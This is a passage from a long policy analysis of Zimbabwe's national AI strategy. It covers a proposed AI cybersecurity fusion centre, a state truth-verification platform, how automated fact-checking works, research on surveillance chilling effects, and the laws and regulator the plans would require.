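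Onyeagoro calls the Shield an AI-driven platform for detecting fraud, while ITWeb Africa describes a broader national programme that would include the training and add real-time fraud detection to the financial and telecoms sectors. The telecoms part comes closest to Sithole's concerns, because it could range from spotting stolen SIM cards to analysing who contacts whom. Neither report says whether the Shield or the operations centre is the Fusion Centre under another name, a part of it or something separate.

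As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have announced the opening of the operations centre or the launch of the Shield, though the Shield's 12 months run until April 2027. The ministry's record on related work is a reason to be cautious about its dates. Tshuma reported in *New Cybersecurity Strategy to boost Zimbabwe’s digital resilience* that Mavetera said in October 2025 that the ministry had finished the National Cybersecurity Strategy. Six months later, Onyeagoro reported that the government was still finalising it. Both reports could be true if a completed draft was waiting for approval, but outsiders still lacked the document most likely to explain how the new centres would work.

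### Control, retention and appeal

Sithole's strongest criticism of the Fusion Centre is that the strategy does not specify rules for control, data retention or appeal. *Zimbabwe Orders Every Ministry to Appoint AI Officer* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in December 2026 that every ministry and agency must draw up an AI implementation plan. The missing rules could still appear elsewhere, most obviously in these plans.

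The ICT ministry is promoting the Cyber Shield, so it might run the Fusion Centre as well. The other likely host is the Monitoring Centre, which already coordinates cybersecurity by law. Putting the Fusion Centre there would give one unit in the President's office both the software that flags unusual behaviour and the equipment for intercepting calls. An analyst who saw a flag could then seek an interception warrant without passing the case to another agency, whereas a separate civilian agency would have to persuade someone else that the flag was worth pursuing.

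The centre must store some traffic records because its software needs several weeks of history to establish a baseline. Security staff also have a fair reason to want more, since intruders can go unnoticed for months. But records kept for years would show almost everyone's contacts, and a future government could search them for reasons nobody had in mind when the centre opened. The usual compromise is to delete ordinary records after a fixed period and keep only those connected to an incident. Under the data protection law, the centre would have to state that period in its notice to POTRAZ, unless it was exempt from giving one.

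People who want to contest a decision would have to rely on existing law. Magaya says the remedy for a fraud flag, for example, lies in the Cyber and Data Protection Act, but the Act's right to object covers only fully automated decisions. Magaya also proposes that every institution using AI name the people responsible for explaining decisions made with its help. This would help a market trader whose mobile-money account had been frozen by mistake, but it would do little for someone the Fusion Centre had flagged and was quietly watching, because that person would have no decision to ask about.

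## The truth-checking platform and access to information: the speech criticism of June 2026

The third system Sithole criticises is the National Reality Check Platform, which would use AI for "truth-verification in media and government communications". The government presents it as an answer to misinformation. The June analysis is almost the only public description of the platform. Wanyama assesses the strategy's safeguards in *Zimbabwe’s National AI Strategy* but does not mention the platform, and Magaya's list of twelve sectors does not include the media.

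According to Sithole, the strategy does not name the institution that would run the platform or set out its criteria, procedures or safeguards. An editor whose story was labelled false would not know whom to ask for a correction. The effect of a "false" label is also unclear. An order to take the story down or a referral to the police would threaten free expression much more seriously than a note that readers can ignore.

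The phrase "government communications" is ambiguous too. The platform might test whether ministers' claims are accurate, which would help voters, though Sithole does not acknowledge this possible benefit. Or it might only confirm that a circular closing schools early came from the education ministry, which does not require anyone to judge whether its contents are true. The ministry can attach a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. If someone changes a word of the circular, the check fails. A platform limited to this would expose forged notices and pose little danger to journalists.

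### How software checks a claim

Suppose an online newspaper writes that a hospital in Mutare has had no insulin since 3 May and that the health minister should be ashamed. An automated system would typically handle this in four steps:

1. **Finding the claim.** The software picks out statements that evidence could confirm or refute. It keeps the part about insulin and drops the opinion about the minister.
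2. **Retrieving evidence.** It turns the claim into search queries and collects relevant passages from news sites, official records and earlier fact-checks.
3. **Judging.** A language model compares each passage with the claim and decides whether the passage supports it, contradicts it or does neither.
4. **Labelling.** The system combines these results into a verdict, such as "true", "false" or "not enough evidence", and the operator decides where the verdict appears.

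If the search finds a ministry press release stating that all provincial hospitals have enough medicine, and two posts from patients who could not get insulin, the verdict depends on how the system weighs them. It will label the story about a shortage false if it ranks official documents highest, but report conflicting evidence if it gives the patients' posts significant weight. Choosing which sources to trust is a political decision when a government runs the system, and more so when the story is about that government.

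Investigative reporting is especially hard to check because the first article to reveal a secret has no other published evidence behind it, so the search finds nothing or only denials. A poorly designed system would treat this lack of confirmation as a sign of falsehood instead of returning "not enough evidence". Checks of satire can fail at the first step, because the software must recognise that a columnist who calls the country a mafia state is not making a literal claim.

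Researchers usually test such systems on claims that professional fact-checkers have already investigated. In one such test, the 2025 AVeriTeC contest, the winning entry found adequate evidence and reached the right verdict for about 33% of claims. Entrants had to use freely downloadable models and spend about a minute on each claim, so the score understates what the best models of late 2026 could do with more time. But a better model could still get the insulin story wrong, because it could reason correctly from an inaccurate press release.

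Sourcing was also a common weakness in a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to questions about the news, and found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them and at least one significant fault of any kind in 45%.

### Checking claims in Shona and isiNdebele

IrokoBench, a set of tests for language models that David Adelani and colleagues published in 2025, covers 17 African languages, including Shona but not isiNdebele. In one of the tests, models must decide whether a sentence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another, which is very close to judging a claim against evidence in fact-checking. The models did markedly worse in the African languages than in English or French, and translating the questions into English first helped some of them. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap. No published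 results appear to exist for a complete fact-checking system in Shona or isiNdebele.

Zimbabwean isiNdebele is close to Zulu and shares its name with a different language in South Africa, so software advertised as supporting "Ndebele" may have been trained on the wrong one. A shortage of written evidence may be a bigger obstacle than grammar. For example, a Shona voice note full of English words might spread a rumour about a village borehole that no newspaper or official record mentions. The technology expert Chris Musodza told the Zimbabwe Independent that people were adapting open-source tools from richer countries, but that Zimbabwe still needed to develop its own.

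### When verification becomes control

Sithole argues that verification becomes hard to distinguish from control when one system can monitor content, classify it and influence how many people see it. Parts of this argument follow from the proposal, while others depend on how the government builds and runs the platform.

| Step in the argument | Does it follow from the proposal? | What it depends on |
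|---|---|---|
| The platform monitors speech | Partly, because it must read the media it checks | Whether it also collects private individuals' posts |
| It classifies speech | Yes, this is its purpose | Who chooses the sources, and whether it can answer "unproven" |
| It affects what people see | No | Whether broadcasters, phone companies or social networks must act on a label |
| It exposes people to punishment | No | Whether police and prosecutors may use a label |

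It would be fairly harmless for the platform to read newspapers and public broadcasts. Zimbabweans also share a great deal of news on WhatsApp, where encryption would hide messages from the platform unless someone in the chat forwarded them. Fact-checkers in other countries often run tip lines for such messages, so the public chooses what to submit. A platform that scanned everyone's public posts and recorded who wrote them would be a surveillance system, even if its only purpose was to correct rumours.

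The government has limited means of changing what people see on foreign social networks. Outside the United States, Meta has reduced the reach of Facebook posts rated false by fact-checkers that the International Fact-Checking Network certifies. The network's code excludes organisations whose editorial work the state controls. The Zimbabwean state has more influence over its own newspapers and broadcaster, and over private stations that need a licence.

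An Indian rule from 2023 shows how official fact-checking can put pressure on companies to remove posts. It allowed a government unit to identify online statements about the central government's business as fake, false or misleading. Social media companies that left those statements up would have risked losing their legal protection from liability for what users post, which would have given them good reason to delete the statements without the unit having to do so. The Bombay High Court struck the rule down in September 2024, partly because its terms were so vague. The published description of Zimbabwe's platform neither includes nor rules out such a penalty.

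Sithole mentions section 164C, the offence of spreading false data, as an added risk without explaining how it would connect to the platform. The most likely connection is that the offence requires the accused to have known the data was false. If a reporter left a story online after the platform had labelled it false, a prosecutor could present the label as proof of that knowledge. This should not persuade a court if the reporter had good grounds to reject the label, but the reporter might have to argue this at trial. A rule that labels have no legal effect and cannot serve as evidence of knowledge would remove most of this danger.

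### The "national interest"

Sithole calls the strategy's undefined references to sovereignty and the national interest "flexible mandates" that officials could interpret broadly. This objection applies most strongly to the truth platform. For example, a report that the army paid US$4 million for a set of trucks could be accurate and still easily be judged harmful to the national interest. An operator responsible for judging both accuracy and harm would be tempted to treat damaging stories as doubtful.

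However, Sithole does not quote any passage that connects the national interest to the platform. In the published summaries, "sovereignty" mostly means keeping data and computing power under Zimbabwean control, which has little to do with what journalists write. Sithole also gives no example of the past restrictions on speech that officials supposedly justified in similar language. The strategy's vague terms would need a binding instrument to take effect.

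The pending Postal and Telecommunications Amendment Bill would let the minister issue binding "policy directions" to the regulator, POTRAZ, on the basis of the national interest, according to MISA Zimbabwe. If POTRAZ ran the platform, which is possible given its role in the AI programme, the minister could perhaps use that power to influence how the platform worked. As MISA Zimbabwe describes it, the bill does not mention the platform, so this is a risk for legislators to remove and not evidence of a plan.

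### Misinformation and who should check it

The government's case starts from the real problem of misinformation and deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images. Soda Zhemu, who succeeded Muswere as information minister, told a broadcasting conference that they threaten "public trust and social stability". Freddy reports in *Government targets deepfakes and fake news in major media policy shift* that Zhemu wanted regulation to be "adaptive rather than restrictive". He proposed co-regulation, in which the state, media companies and professional bodies would set and enforce standards together. Mlondolozi Ndlovu, an advocacy official at MISA's Harare branch, supported the idea.

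In *Access to information*, MISA Zimbabwe says that false information pollutes public debate, fuels polarisation and threatens social cohesion, and in *Rise of AI, its dual role in journalism, need careful examination* (2025), it calls for new regulations on deepfakes. The disagreement is therefore over who should decide what is false, and with what powers.

Fact-checkers also have good reason to use software. On election day, they may have as little as 24 hours to debunk a false claim, the Zimbabwe Independent reports, and the volume of claims can overwhelm them. A program can match a new rumour to an earlier correction within seconds. But fact-checkers who examine a claim by the ruling party or the opposition get labelled as supporters of the other side, and this suspicion would be more justified for a government-run platform. Around the August 2023 elections, ZANU-PF spread narratives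 meant to discredit election monitors and foreign observers, and state media amplified them. A state-run checker would have had to rule against its own side during the campaign.

Zambia and Malawi use a different model called iVerify, a fact-checking system supported by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). The Zambian version, which UNDP and the Panos Institute relaunched for the 2026 elections, combines AI monitoring and early warnings with human verification, according to UNDP. A coalition of media institutions, civil society groups, government bodies, digital platforms and development partners oversees its use. MISA's Malawi chapter has promoted the system. The chapter's president, Golden Matonga, called iVerify Malawi "our considered effort" to bring integrity to the information available to voters, UNDP reports.

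The Zambian coalition is not fully independent of the state. UNDP's *Truth in the Time of tailored Algorithms* identifies its chairperson, Patricia Luhanga, as the corporate affairs manager of the Electoral Commission of Zambia. Many election rumours concern the commission, so she has an obvious conflict of interest. However, some coalition members can object publicly if the commission tries to protect itself, which a ministry's own staff could not easily do. UNDP says iVerify has played a crucial role against misinformation in several countries, but UNDP promotes the tool, so it is not a neutral judge.

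A state-run platform could draw on a permanent budget, while a donor-funded project may close when its grant runs out. The state-run platform could also consult official records directly, but the government can supply records without controlling the verdicts. For instance, the health ministry could publish hospitals' insulin stocks each week and let journalists and an independent checker compare them with what patients report.

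Education is another option. MISA Zimbabwe's *Media and Information Literacy key to access to information* (2025) describes a national strategy for teaching people to think critically about what they read. Such teaching avoids giving anyone official authority over the truth, but it takes years and would do little about a rumour that starts on the morning of an election.

### Published data and the people who can use it

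On access to information, Sithole argues that "availability does not equate to accessibility". According to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, 58.4% of Zimbabweans were offline in 2024. POTRAZ has reported internet penetration above 70% in recent years, but it counts active subscriptions, and one person can have several SIM cards. The ITU figure is the better guide to how many people could open a government website.

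Sithole says access varies by place, income and sex, but gives no figures. According to the ITU's 2024 estimates for Africa as a whole, about 57% of people in towns and cities used the internet, compared with 23% in rural areas, and 43% of men used it, compared with 31% of women. The gaps in Zimbabwe may be larger or smaller.

The cost of internet access is harder to measure. In 2023 the British comparison site Cable.co.uk put the average price of a gigabyte of mobile data in Zimbabwe at US$43.75, the highest of the 237 countries and territories it ranked. Official and street exchange rates were far apart at the time, which made dollar prices unreliable, and the real cost was probably much lower. The satellite service Starlink has been an alternative since September 2024, but its cheapest plan cost about US$30 a month at launch, plus the price of the dish, which is far too much for many rural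 families. Electricity is a further constraint, since only 62% of the population has access to it, according to MISA Zimbabwe's *Internet affordability and access in Zimbabwe*.

These figures matter less for Project Pangolin than Sithole suggests, because most farmers would lack the accreditation to log in even with a fast connection. Connectivity matters more for the public dashboards mentioned in the OECD entry. People offline could still learn what a dashboard shows if a reporter explained it on the radio, provided reporters were free to criticise what they found.

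The data also has to exist and be current, since even a well-designed dashboard would be of little use with figures from three years ago. MISA Zimbabwe points to staff shortages at the national statistics agency, ZimStat, and the United Nations ranked Zimbabwe 149th of 193 countries for e-government in 2024 (Kassouwi, 2026, *Zimbabwe Targets AI-Driven Growth Under New National Strategy*).

Dashboards are a poor substitute for the right to request information. The ICT minister, Tatenda Mavetera, has defended the government's record by citing section 62 of the Constitution, which guarantees access to information, according to NewsDay's *Zim aligns cyber law with African digital rights framework*. The Freedom of Information Act of 2020 puts that right into practice by letting people request records in writing, and officials generally have 21 days to respond. A written request does not require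 an internet connection, and it can cover documents the government would not have chosen to publish. For the AI programme, these might include contracts or accuracy test results.

### Low trust in official information

Sithole adds that people may not believe official information even when they can get it, again citing the Trust and Safety Index, which Sithole says also shows low trust in government communications. The June analysis does not state who produced the index, how many people it surveyed or what the scores were, so readers cannot tell whether trust is unusually low. CIPESA also describes public trust in Zimbabwe's state institutions as weakened, which makes Sithole's claim more plausible but does not supply the missing numbers.

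If trust is as low as Sithole believes, the Reality Check Platform would struggle to change many minds. Some readers might even take a "false" label as a sign that a story had embarrassed someone powerful. This weakens the fear that the platform would shape public opinion by persuasion, but critics could still fear forced removal or prosecution, which would work whether or not anyone believed the label.

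### The language of AI and the Nzwisiso.ai campaign

Developers build most AI tools in English, and Sithole says Shona, isiNdebele and other local languages have few terms to describe them. Someone who has never come across a word for "algorithm" may find it hard to ask how a lender used one to decide on their loan. But people can borrow or coin words quickly when they need them, as Zimbabweans did with mobile phones. UNDP's *Zimbabwe's AI Moment* reports that start-ups are already experimenting with chatbots in local languages. A translated glossary would not be enough, because many English speakers could not define "algorithm" either.

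Plain examples would probably help more. A presenter could explain in Shona that a bank's computer compared a customer with thousands of earlier borrowers and predicted that the customer would not repay. Without learning any new vocabulary, listeners would know what had happened and could ask which facts the computer used and whether a person had checked the result.

Nzwisiso.ai, the strategy's literacy campaign, could do this through its planned radio programmes and community meetings, which do not depend on the internet. Sagomba calls it perhaps the most important of the flagship projects for ordinary people, but still asks whether it will reach elderly people and those offline. Its reach will also depend on language. The Zimbabwe Independent's *Time to bring people into AI strategy conversation* urges the ministry to explain the strategy in Shona, Ndebele and English, but the Constitution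 recognises 16 languages, including Tonga, Kalanga and sign language.

The campaign aims to reach 60% of adults by 2030, which iAfrica calls one of the most ambitious targets in any African AI strategy, but "reach" could mean very different things. A short radio advertisement might reach millions of people and teach them almost nothing. The ministry could measure the campaign better by asking a sample of listeners, in their own languages, whether they know how to complain about an automated decision.

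## Does surveillance make Zimbabweans censor themselves?

In the June analysis, Sithole predicts that the planned systems would discourage people from speaking freely without banning anything. Sithole writes that journalists, human rights defenders and ordinary citizens may hold back because they cannot tell what the state will see or what its software will treat as risky. This is usually called a chilling effect. Sithole cites no studies of it, although researchers have interviewed Zimbabweans about it and others have tried to measure it in the United States.

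Surveillance can deter crimes such as fraud, which is welcome, but the worry is that it also deters lawful acts, such as criticising a minister, going to a rally or ringing a reporter. Nobody can count the lawful acts that never happen. An observer at a protest, for example, cannot see how many people stayed at home because of the cameras. Partly for this reason, American judges have been sceptical of claims about this kind of deterrence. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to government surveillance and called such fears "too speculative" (Penney, 2016, *Chilling Effects*).

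### What people under surveillance stopped doing

The most direct evidence from Zimbabwe comes from 12 interviews that Stevens, Fussey and colleagues conducted for *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* (2023). Eleven were with people the state had targeted, including human rights defenders, civil society leaders, opposition politicians and media workers, and one was with a state security agent. The researchers found the interviewees through trusted local contacts, and several other people declined or never replied.

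One activist described writing posts and deleting them several times, first on her own accounts and then on her organisation's. An artist had turned down well-paying clients because the work might cause conflict with the authorities. Another interviewee had stopped organising large demonstrations and held small ones with trusted friends instead. Few interviewees had gone completely silent. One still spoke about sensitive subjects but chose each phrase to avoid giving an agent grounds to act.

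Journalists have reported similar effects. Stevens and colleagues cite research by Munoriyarwa and Chiumbu, who found that the record-keeping rules in the 2007 interception law had frightened reporters, increased their self-censorship and limited their access to sources.

The effect of surveillance is hard to separate from the effect of violence in these accounts. Several interviewees knew of activists whom unidentified men had abducted, and some had been abducted themselves. Someone who stops posting after a colleague disappears may fear abduction more than monitoring. Stevens and colleagues treat the two as parts of one system, which is probably how their interviewees experience them. As a result, the study cannot show what monitoring would do in a country where criticism carried no penalty.

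A study of eleven surveillance targets also cannot show how common self-censorship is. The researchers chose them because the state had watched them, so they have probably fared worse than most Zimbabweans. But the study also leaves out people who were too frightened to meet a researcher.

*The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) draws on 44 interviews, 32 in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. The Zimbabwean interviews appear to be the ones already discussed, since many of the quotations match, so they are probably not new evidence. In Uganda, a government critic said that nervous media owners had persuaded him to tone down his television appearances, and that he now spoke "in parables". Ugandans and Zimbabweans described much the same changes in behaviour, which makes it less likely that the pattern is due to something specific to Zimbabwean politics.

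The two articles give different contexts for an activist's statement that she "started seeing shadows everywhere" and began leaving bars without saying goodbye to her friends. Stevens and colleagues place it after her discovery that a lover was a state agent, while Murray and colleagues place it after a remark about hearing that comrades were under surveillance. Both versions may come from one long answer, but the difference matters. If hearing about the surveillance of others is enough to cause this fear, surveillance can affect many more people than the state watches.

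### How distrust spreads

Much of the damage the interviewees described was to their relationships. An activist who learns that somebody nearby is passing on information, but not who, becomes wary of everyone and works with fewer people. Others notice that the activist is in trouble and keep away, in case the attention spreads to them.

One interviewee said three or four colleagues had admitted within a year that someone had offered them money for information. This person no longer left the office unlocked or coffee unattended in the kitchen. After another activist's arrest, several women's rights organisations distanced themselves from her group. A third interviewee suspected members of their family.

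WhatsApp's encryption does not protect people from other members of their groups, who can take screenshots. One interviewee's uncle shared a joke prayer about the former president in a group he trusted, and someone reported him to the police, who arrested him. Stevens and colleagues point out that informers are often cheaper than technical surveillance in Zimbabwe, whereas technical surveillance is often cheaper in richer countries.

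This complicates Sithole's argument, because much of the existing fear does not depend on AI and would remain if the government scrapped the strategy. But an informer has to join a group to inform on it, while software that examined traffic records across a whole network could draw attention to people no informer had met. It might therefore extend the same suspicion to quieter citizens.

### How free people say they are to speak

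A much larger survey gives a less bleak picture. Between 1 and 15 June 2024, Afrobarometer, a research network that polls across Africa, asked 1,200 Zimbabwean adults face to face, "In this country, how free are you to say what you think?" *Zimbabweans support media’s watchdog role, split on whether there is press freedom* (Mpako and Moyo-Nyede, 2025) reports that 32% answered "completely free", 32% "somewhat free", and 35% either "not very free" or "not at all free". The margin of error is three percentage points.

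Most Zimbabweans surveyed said they feel at least somewhat free to speak, and about a third said they do not. Someone who feels "somewhat free" may still avoid certain subjects. The question also does not mention surveillance, so respondents could have been thinking of the police, an employer or a village headman. People who are afraid to speak openly may well hide that fear from an interviewer, which would make the true level of fear higher than the survey suggests, though nobody can say by how much.

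Only 5% had posted about politics or community affairs on social media in the past year, while 39% regularly got news there. The gap may not reflect self-censorship, since people in most countries read far more than they post, and mobile data is expensive.

Averages can also hide the views of the people most likely to speak in public. Mpako and Moyo-Nyede found that 36% of respondents with post-secondary education thought the country's media were free, compared with 60% of those with primary schooling or less. That question was about the press, not the respondents' own speech, but the gap suggests that a national figure may not represent the newsrooms and activist groups Sithole has in mind.

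Zimbabwe's result is not unusual in Africa. Afrobarometer found that majorities felt "completely" free to speak in only 13 of 38 countries, according to allAfrica's *Demand for Civic Space Holds Strong Across Africa*. Zimbabwe, where 32% felt this way, is not one of them.

The Observer Zimbabwe's *Zimbabweans’ fear of politically motivated violence has declined* cites Afrobarometer's finding that the share of Zimbabweans who feared intimidation or violence during election campaigns fell from about four-fifths in 2009 to under a third in 2024. In those years the state opened its data centre and signed its first agreements for facial recognition, so the trend fits badly with the idea that more surveillance brings more fear. The 2009 survey followed an exceptionally violent election, so some decline was likely whatever equipment the government bought. Still, people's fear seems to depend more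 on what has recently happened to their neighbours than on the technology the state owns.

All these answers also predate the strategy, which Cabinet approved 16 months after the interviews.

### Searches and page views after the Snowden leaks

Researchers need to compare behaviour with and without surveillance to find out whether it causes self-censorship. Edward Snowden gave them an opportunity in June 2013 by revealing how widely the US National Security Agency (NSA) monitored the internet. The agency had been doing this for years, so it was the public's knowledge of the monitoring that changed suddenly.

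*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google's published data on 282 search terms in eleven countries. Independent raters judged each term's sensitivity, including whether it might get the user into trouble with the government. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker reports that American searches for the terms most likely to cause such trouble fell by around 5%.

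Marthews and Tucker also looked at ten of America's trading partners, but summaries of those results conflict. Tucker says users in those countries also searched less on average.

StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a New Zealand statistics blog, reported instead that the change appeared only in the United States. It called the effect small but definite, and said it was "a wild exaggeration" to claim, as two tweets had, that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words.

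Penney used an interrupted time series, projecting the trend in Wikipedia page views before June 2013 forward and checking whether the real figures departed from it. The articles covered 48 topics that the US Department of Homeland Security tracks on social media, such as dirty bombs and jihad, according to Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real*. Over a 32-month period, average monthly views were 526,614 lower after June 2013 than before, a fall of about 19.5% (Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*). Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports a drop of nearly 30%. The larger figure apparently describes the sudden fall just after the leaks, while the smaller one compares averages for the whole periods before and after.

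Penney also found that the trend had changed, which suggests that readers did not simply return once the news faded. But the method is reliable only if nothing else changed interest in those topics at the same time. A war can send millions of readers to articles about armed groups, and Penney had to deal with one such spike in the data. Page views also cannot show who stayed away or why.

In a later review, *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, Tucker (2021) calls the effect on searches and Wikipedia use meaningful. Tucker helped produce some of the evidence for this effect, so the review is not independent. None of the evidence measures what people say in public, and Americans reading Wikipedia risked much less than a Zimbabwean who insults the President.

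### Experiments on monitoring and fear

Experiments are better at testing whether surveillance causes self-censorship. Researchers assign people to groups at random, tell one group about surveillance, and compare how the groups behave. Elizabeth Stoycheff did this with Americans in 2016, using an invented Facebook post about air strikes on the Islamic State group. According to Stevens and colleagues, people who had read about government surveillance were less willing to comment when they thought others disagreed with them. In a 2018 experiment, Stoycheff and colleagues found a similar reluctance to take part in politics online. Stevens and colleagues question how far such results apply outside experiments, where people have more to lose and more time to forget a warning.

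Young ran an experiment with 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe. Some did an exercise that made them mildly afraid, and the others did a neutral one. In *The Psychology of State Repression* (2018), Young reports that the frightened group was less willing to dissent, both when answering hypothetical questions and when making a real choice. An earlier abstract, Stanford FSI's *Psychology of Political Risk in Autocracy* (2016), puts the drop in the real choice at 14–23%. Fear also made people more pessimistic and less willing to take risks.

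Young did not tell anyone that the state was watching, so the experiment does not test surveillance directly. The interviewees said that surveillance frightened them, but the interviews cannot establish whether fear reduces dissent. Young shows that even mild fear can do so among Zimbabweans like them.

There is less evidence on whether monitoring by AI has a stronger effect than monitoring by people, as Sithole assumes. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek published four experiments in 2024 with about 1,200 participants. People monitored by an algorithm generally felt they had less autonomy than people monitored by a human, and they expressed a stronger intention to resist. Those asked to come up with ideas also performed worse. The experiments mostly used work tasks and did not involve police, so they offer only modest support for Sithole's claim about political speech.

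### People who carry on speaking

Resistance is common in Zimbabwe too. One activist told Stevens and colleagues that about a third of what they tweeted came from people in government, business and civil society who were afraid to post it themselves. The information still reached the public, but the activist took the risk for all of them. Print journalists have described leaving fewer digital traces and rethinking where they meet sources. EU SEE (2025), a project that monitors conditions for civil society, reports constant surveillance and threats against Zimbabwean groups but also some continuing engagement.

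Repression can even make people more willing to protest. Around the 2018 election, researchers repeatedly questioned a panel of mostly urban Zimbabweans over WhatsApp, reaching 219 to 242 of them each time. When opposition supporters and unaffiliated voters learned of threats or violence in their own communities, their stated willingness to protest rose by about half a point on a four-point scale. The increase had disappeared by the next round of calls.

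This seems to contradict Young's experiment, probably because the two studies captured different emotions. People in the panel who knew of local repression reported more anger, whereas Young deliberately induced fear. Secret monitoring may be more likely to produce fear, since there is no beating to be outraged by and nobody in particular to blame.

People who believe they are being watched do not always change their behaviour. Pacific Standard cites a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 70.7% believed the government was monitoring them, yet 89.1% said they had not changed what they did online, though people may underestimate how much they have adapted.

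### Fear of a system that does not yet exist

A surveillance system can affect people even before it works, because they respond to what they believe about it. Zimbabwean officials have sometimes encouraged people to believe they are being watched. In 2021 the information minister said that the government had a "cyber-team" constantly monitoring social media. When one activist went to a police station to give notice of a meeting, officers questioned her about her posts instead. In 2007 the state secretly filmed the bedroom of Pius Ncube, a Catholic archbishop who had criticised Mugabe, and the footage appeared on the television news. Ncube resigned and stopped commenting on politics. Stevens and colleagues report that a security minister later warned other critics that the state could visit their bedrooms too.

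The government presented the AI strategy as a plan for better services and economic growth, and many Zimbabweans have probably never heard of the Fusion Centre. No published survey appears to have measured public awareness of the centre or its effect on what people say. An early effect is most likely among journalists and activists, who follow such plans and already have reasons to expect the worst. If officials hinted that the centre could read private messages, fear could spread much further, even if the software could not read them.

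Clear public limits on the centre might reduce that fear if people believed them. Secrecy would not reliably prevent the fear, since the American studies found that people changed their behaviour after a secret programme became public.

Researchers could prepare now to measure any chilling effect. Afrobarometer could add a question about online monitoring to its survey before the centre opens and repeat it afterwards. Newsrooms could keep a monthly count of confidential tips, without recording who sent them. Both comparisons would need a known starting date, so a gradual, unannounced launch would make the effect much harder to detect.

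## From strategy to rules: responses, bills and the AI Charter, June to December 2026

Sithole's June analysis says the strategy has "no direct legal force" but still treats it as a threat to three constitutional rights. Sithole argues that ministers will use the strategy "to justify legislation, regulations, and institutional mandates", and that officials may bring the riskiest systems into use before Parliament has written safeguards. Sithole thinks campaigners must act soon, because they will lose their chance to influence the rules as officials draft the legislation.

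The first answer is a prediction, with little evidence yet to test it. Cabinet approved the main pending bill on communications in 2025, before the strategy's launch, so the bill can't count as a law that the strategy inspired. The strategy could also inspire better laws. On 1 July, MISA Zimbabwe asked for a review of that bill and two existing Acts, with the strategy as a "guiding framework" for rights-based governance. The group evidently expects the strategy to influence legislators and thinks some of that influence could be good.

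### What ministers can build without a new law

Sithole's second answer is stronger. Magaya points to sections 116 and 117 of the Constitution, which give the power to make law to the Legislature (Parliament and the President). A Cabinet decision cannot create an offence or a regulator with legal powers. But a government does not need a new Act to buy servers, hire analysts or reorganise an office. It needs money voted by Parliament, and it has to follow the procurement rules. Officials need a specific legal power when they want to do something that would otherwise violate people's rights, such as reading their messages.

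On that basis, the government could probably build much of what Sithole criticises under the laws it already has.

| Proposed system | What the government could probably do now | What would need a further legal power |
|---|---|---|
| Project Pangolin | Build the platform and connect records that ministries already hold, after notifying POTRAZ | Reuse those records for incompatible purposes, where no security exemption applies |
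| AI–Cybersecurity Fusion Centre | Monitor the government's own networks, perhaps within the Monitoring Centre | Scan the content of everyone's private messages without individual warrants |
| National Reality Check Platform | Publish verdicts on news stories | Order a newspaper or social network to remove a story |

The National Data Centre is a precedent, since it opened more than a year before the data protection law came into force.

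The most intrusive uses would still need a further power, which limits Sithole's argument. How much protection this gives depends on whether officials respect the limit and courts enforce it. Zimbabwe's record is mixed. In 2004, in *Law Society of Zimbabwe v Minister of Transport*, the Supreme Court found the bulk interception powers in the Postal and Telecommunications Act too vague and struck them down, as Saki recounts in the African Human Rights Law Journal. Three years later the government replaced them with the Interception of Communications Act and its system of ministerial warrants. Saki also says the secret filming of Archbishop Pius Ncube in 2007 took place outside the law.

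The lawyers in the 2004 case could ask the judges to examine a published statute, but nobody could have challenged the filming of Ncube in advance, because nobody outside the security services knew about it. A monitoring system that officials set up quietly, by internal instruction, would be more like the filming. This supports Sithole's fear of systems that arrive before laws, though a law would not stop agents who were prepared to ignore it.

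### A regulator without a statute

Magaya shares Sithole's concern about missing legislation but rates the strategy much more highly. Magaya calls it structurally sound, says the five flagship projects make it fairly specific, and ranks the consultations among the more open on the continent. A launch by the head of state should also help the ICT ministry get money from the Treasury and cooperation from other ministries.

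Magaya's main objection is that no Act establishes the National Digital Regulatory Committee, the proposed AI regulator. No Act establishes the proposed council or implementation office either. Without an Act, the committee could meet and give advice, but it could not fine a bank for using a biased lending program or order a ministry to switch off a camera network. Magaya wants a bill to create the committee within twelve months, and a draft AI Act within twelve to eighteen. It is unclear whether these are one bill or two.

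Magaya cites the European Union as a warning about speed. The EU published its first policy paper on AI in February 2020 and took about four and a half years to bring an AI Act into force. By then, European regulators had been enforcing a general data protection law for more than six years. Even so, in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone some of the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027. Zimbabwe has much less enforcement experience. Magaya's timetable looks optimistic beside these dates, although it covers only the introduction of a bill, not the years of practice needed to make a law work.

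Enforcing the Cyber and Data Protection Act might help sooner. Magaya says many organisations in Zimbabwe already use AI in ways that the Act's rules on automated processing cover, and that a significant number do not know this. A regulator could start with those organisations now. Magaya also asks the government to publish a comparison of the Act and the strategy, identifying the gaps between them, which would show how much new law the country needs.

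The strategy has no published implementation budget either. Zimbabwe has an unstable currency and unresolved foreign debt, so some of the projects may never be carried out. A shortage of money would not necessarily reduce the danger of surveillance, because the government could fund the Fusion Centre and leave the literacy campaign to donors. Without published costs, outsiders would learn of that choice late.

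Magaya founded Curia Advisory, a Harare firm that advises organisations on AI governance and compliance, and an AI Act would probably bring it clients. The argument about the regulator does not depend on Magaya's word, however, because anyone can check whether Parliament has passed an Act to create one.

### CIPESA's assessment and the zero score

Wanyama, writing for CIPESA, argues that other African governments could learn from Zimbabwe's strategy but has reservations about its safeguards. The six pillars offer a practical order of work, from training people to international partnerships, and the emphasis on local data infrastructure could reduce dependence on foreign companies. However, Wanyama notes that Zimbabwe has invested in "smart city" systems that can monitor citizens in opaque ways, and argues that the strategy does not do enough to protect people whose schools, clinics and public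 offices start using AI.

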